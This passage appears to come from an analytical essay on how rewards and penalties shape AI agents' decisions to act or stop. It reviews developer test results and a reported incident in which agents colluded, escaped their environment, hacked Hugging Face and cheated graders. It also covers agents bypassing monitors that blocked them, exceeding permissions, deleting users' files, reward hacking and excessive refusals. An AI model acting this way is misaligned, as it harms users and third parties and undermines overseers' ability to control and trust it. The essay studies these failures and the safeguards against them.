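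A small program trained on the activity of all these components decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did. The models therefore held some information about when to abstain that they did not fully use in their choices. Because the prompts stated no penalty, this result can't show whether a larger penalty would have made the models use that information.

### Agents that can quit

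An agent has to notice for itself that it faces a risky choice, unlike a model answering a quiz. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested 12 models as agents on simulated tasks, with and without instructions to quit when the risk was unclear. Explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for proprietary models. Average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Safety therefore improved substantially with little loss of helpfulness, although the average could hide tasks that the agents quit for no good reason.

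The instruction states no penalty, so the result resembles the effect of Moon's "I abstain" line more than a response to stakes. It shows that agents quit more safely when the prompt describes quitting as an acceptable choice, but not whether they quit more readily when the possible harm is worse.

Reversibility would be a good way to test that. Suppose an agent can run the 80/20 server command in two versions of a task. In the first, it can restore lost data and the penalty is 0.2, while in the second, the loss is permanent and the penalty is 20. The break-even chance of success is about 17% in the first version and 95% in the second, so the agent should run the command only in the first. The test would also need a third version with permanent loss but a penalty of 1, where the break-even chance is 50% and the agent should run the command. Without it, an agent that refuses when the loss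 is permanent might simply be reacting to the phrase "cannot be undone", much as the small models reacted to a line about how to reply.

### Points in a prompt and rewards in training

Points in a prompt are only text, so a wrong answer does not change the model's parameters. A model that ignores a stated penalty of 10 might still learn from a training penalty of 10, as the separately trained models of Mohamadi and colleagues did. A model that calculates expected values perfectly when a prompt lists the points may also behave quite differently when the prompt lists none, which is the usual situation for a deployed agent.

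A list of points also makes a test easy to recognise. A model could treat the questions as an exam, where guessing has usually been rewarded, or could take more care than it would in ordinary work. Either would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. Wu and colleagues point out that real risks tend to appear in descriptions, such as a note of a patient's other illnesses, and rarely as numbers. A test built on such descriptions would be harder to recognise and closer to an agent's work. But researchers would have to decide how large a penalty each description implies, and they would lose the exact threshold that makes the present tests easy to score.

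## Reports on deployed agents

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. Recent cards include figures for how often agents delete data, exceed their permissions or get round a restriction to finish a task. They contain much less information about the rewards that produced this behaviour.

### Tests of destructive and out-of-scope actions

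OpenAI noticed that Codex, its coding agent, was more likely to attempt destructive actions when it came across the user's edits. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI addressed this during reinforcement learning by having a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked and rewarding the agent if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the prompt so that the agent would ask about such conflicts before continuing.

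A bonus of 2 for leaving the edits alone discourages reverting them as much as a penalty of 2 for reverting them, because only the difference in reward between the outcomes matters. The card doesn't specify the size of the bonus or whether an agent could earn it by doing nothing useful.

According to a copy of the results at OwnYourAI, the score for avoiding destructive actions was 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. thezvi points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that this still leaves a 12% failure rate. Failures halved between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, but the models differ in other ways too, so the bonus may not account for the whole drop.

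OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of actions. In one set of tests, agents worked in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and files or accounts that were easy to confuse. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting). The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

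| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every task had a safe route to completion. As with Li and Shi's neutral rules, even a tiny penalty should then deter an agent from the risky action if it knows about the safe route and loses nothing by taking it. The failures therefore probably happened in large part because agents overlooked the risk or misread their instructions.

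OpenAI also tested what agents do when something blocks them. In one test, a second model that reviews risky commands had just blocked a request and returned an instruction not to try anything similar. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. When the barrier was only a warning in the environment, such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes.

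A harder test used hacking exercises that were extremely difficult or impossible. OpenAI planted a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure 55.4% of the time at maximum effort. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other tasks, and that it didn't build training environments to match this test. This is some evidence that Astra learned to avoid unauthorised attacks from training on other tasks, though OpenAI hasn't published the penalties.

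The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found limits to that restraint. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Both sets of runs used the same trained model, so a difference in training penalties can't explain the change. But Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

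Serious violations were far rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI had each model redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It found 73 for Sol, about one in 740 tasks, and 34 for Astra, about one in 1,600. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in violations was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness.

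Anthropic's cards also describe reckless actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior* by hugobowne, the company calls an action reckless if it ignores common-sense or explicitly stated safety constraints. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also had fewer excessive refusals. A larger penalty alone would tend to reduce harmful actions but increase refusals, so the fall in both suggests that Opus 4.8 was better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, whether or not its penalties changed. Anthropic says that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively.

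### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models without the safeguards it uses for customers. Agents that were supposed to work alone began to communicate, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents took part in the communication and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

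The agents were trying to pass the test. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most already had the required answer but had cheated to get it, and they expected the scorer to check for this. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check, so the attack could not improve their scores. The agents had badly overestimated what they could gain, whatever penalty they expected.

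Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because it seemed useful to the group and they were inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own expected reward would have no reason to do that, so the break-even rule describes this behaviour poorly. A few agents refused to take part.

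OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a positive reward. Other agents also earned rewards after going outside their permitted environment, and this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. OpenAI says these rewards may have contributed to the attack. If a grader counts cheating as a success, it never applies the penalty, whatever its size. The report does not list the rewards for cheating, honest failure and stopping together.

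The impossible tasks increased the incentive to cheat. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly, cheating earns 1 in a tenth of attempts, and both failed cheating and stopping earn 0. Cheating is then worth 0.1 on average, so the agent has no reason to stop. A reward above 0.1 for stopping would remove the incentive to cheat even without a penalty.

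OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders will have to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. If stopping always earned 0.3, an agent would earn more on average by giving up on any solvable task where its chance of success was below 30%.

### Deleted files

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, collects reports from ordinary users who had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol that summer. The head of one company said that Sol had deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. A developer lost a production database after the agent ran destructive tests without being asked.

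According to a summary on the website 0dev, OpenAI responded by telling Codex not to reuse system environment variables, which programs often use to store folder locations. It also strengthened automatic checks on high-risk deletions and added safety training with reinforcement learning. The instruction about variables suggests that the agent was sometimes wrong about which folder it was deleting. A larger penalty would do little to prevent such mistakes. But the added training suggests that OpenAI also saw something to correct in the model's behaviour.

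### Why a harmful act does not reveal the penalty

Suppose an agent runs the 80/20 server command, although stopping would have earned 0, and destroys somebody's data. Its developers might have set the penalty at 3, in which case the agent correctly followed its reward. But they might also have set it at 20, and there are several ways the agent could still have run the command:

- The grader used in training caught less than 24% of harms, so the command had a higher expected reward than stopping.
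- The agent thought the command was 97% safe, which is above the break-even chance of 95.2%.
- The agent had learned to be careful with customer databases in training but did not apply this to an unfamiliar kind of storage.

These agents all look the same from the outside. Raising the penalty from 3 to 20 would fix the first agent, but the others already have a penalty of 20.

Developers could separate the causes by publishing a few more facts:

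| Possible cause | What developers would need to publish |
|---|---|
| The penalty was too small | The reward for success, stopping, harmless failure and harm, and how training normalised them |
| The grader missed the harm | The share of known harmful runs that it caught, and the rewards the others received |
| The agent misjudged the odds | Its estimates before acting, compared with results over many repeated runs |
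| Training did not generalise | Rates of the same act in familiar and unfamiliar tasks |

There may be more than one cause, so retraining would give the best evidence. A developer could train copies of a model with different penalties, or with a better grader and the same penalty, and repeat the test that went wrong. This would be expensive for a large model, but a smaller one might be enough to show which change matters.

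Independent investigators have not yet had the chance to do this for the Hugging Face incident. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes.

Changing the prompt can rule out some explanations with less effort. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these hacking tests could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. As in AISI's test, the model's training had not changed, so that training had not made it disregard such limits in every setting. The result doesn't give the size of any penalty, because clearer instructions could affect both what the agent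 treats as forbidden and its estimate of the chance of detection.

### Confirmation, permissions and backups

Products add safeguards beyond the model's training. On a user's own computer, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox, which blocks network access and limits edits to the current project. The user can approve a command that needs wider access. In every deletion report that Vaughan collected, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox. We would expect this if the sandbox works, but Vaughan has no figures for how many people use each setting.

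Restrictions only help while people keep them on. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no internet access, but users said they understood the risks and wanted more flexibility, partly because agents often need to install missing software. OpenAI now lets users choose which sites an agent can reach.

Codex also has an auto-review mode, in which another model checks commands that need extra permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use it, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this system can pause or end an agent's work. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted it more than a day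 before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident and made the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do worse on a new kind of attack.

Asking for confirmation interrupts the user, but OpenAI's results for the confirmation policy don't include the number of requests. The policy prevented about 108 misaligned outcomes per 1,000 tasks with Sol but only about 4 with Astra. Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, which had about 1.6 requests for approval per run, allows a rough estimate. If OpenAI's policy interrupted people equally often, they would get about 15 requests for each misaligned outcome prevented with Sol and about 400 with Astra.

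Whether 400 requests are too many depends on the harm. If each interruption loses the user a hundredth of the value of a finished task, the policy is worthwhile for Astra when an average bad outcome is worse than losing four finished tasks. An unauthorised payment could easily be that bad, but a misdirected internal message might not be. Bad outcomes are rarer in everyday work than in these deliberately difficult tests, so preventing each one would take more requests. As models improve, it therefore makes more sense to ask only about the few steps that could cause severe harm and are hard to undo.

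Backups help with the mistakes that get through, provided the agent can't damage the backup too. Many programmers rely on Git, which records earlier versions of their files, but OpenAI's examples of dangerous operations include Git commands that discard unsaved changes, delete files Git has never recorded or overwrite the shared history. A separate copy that the agent has no permission to change protects against all of these, but only for work done before the last backup. A backup can't reverse a payment or a password leak, so actions that risk either still need a limit or a confirmation beforehand.
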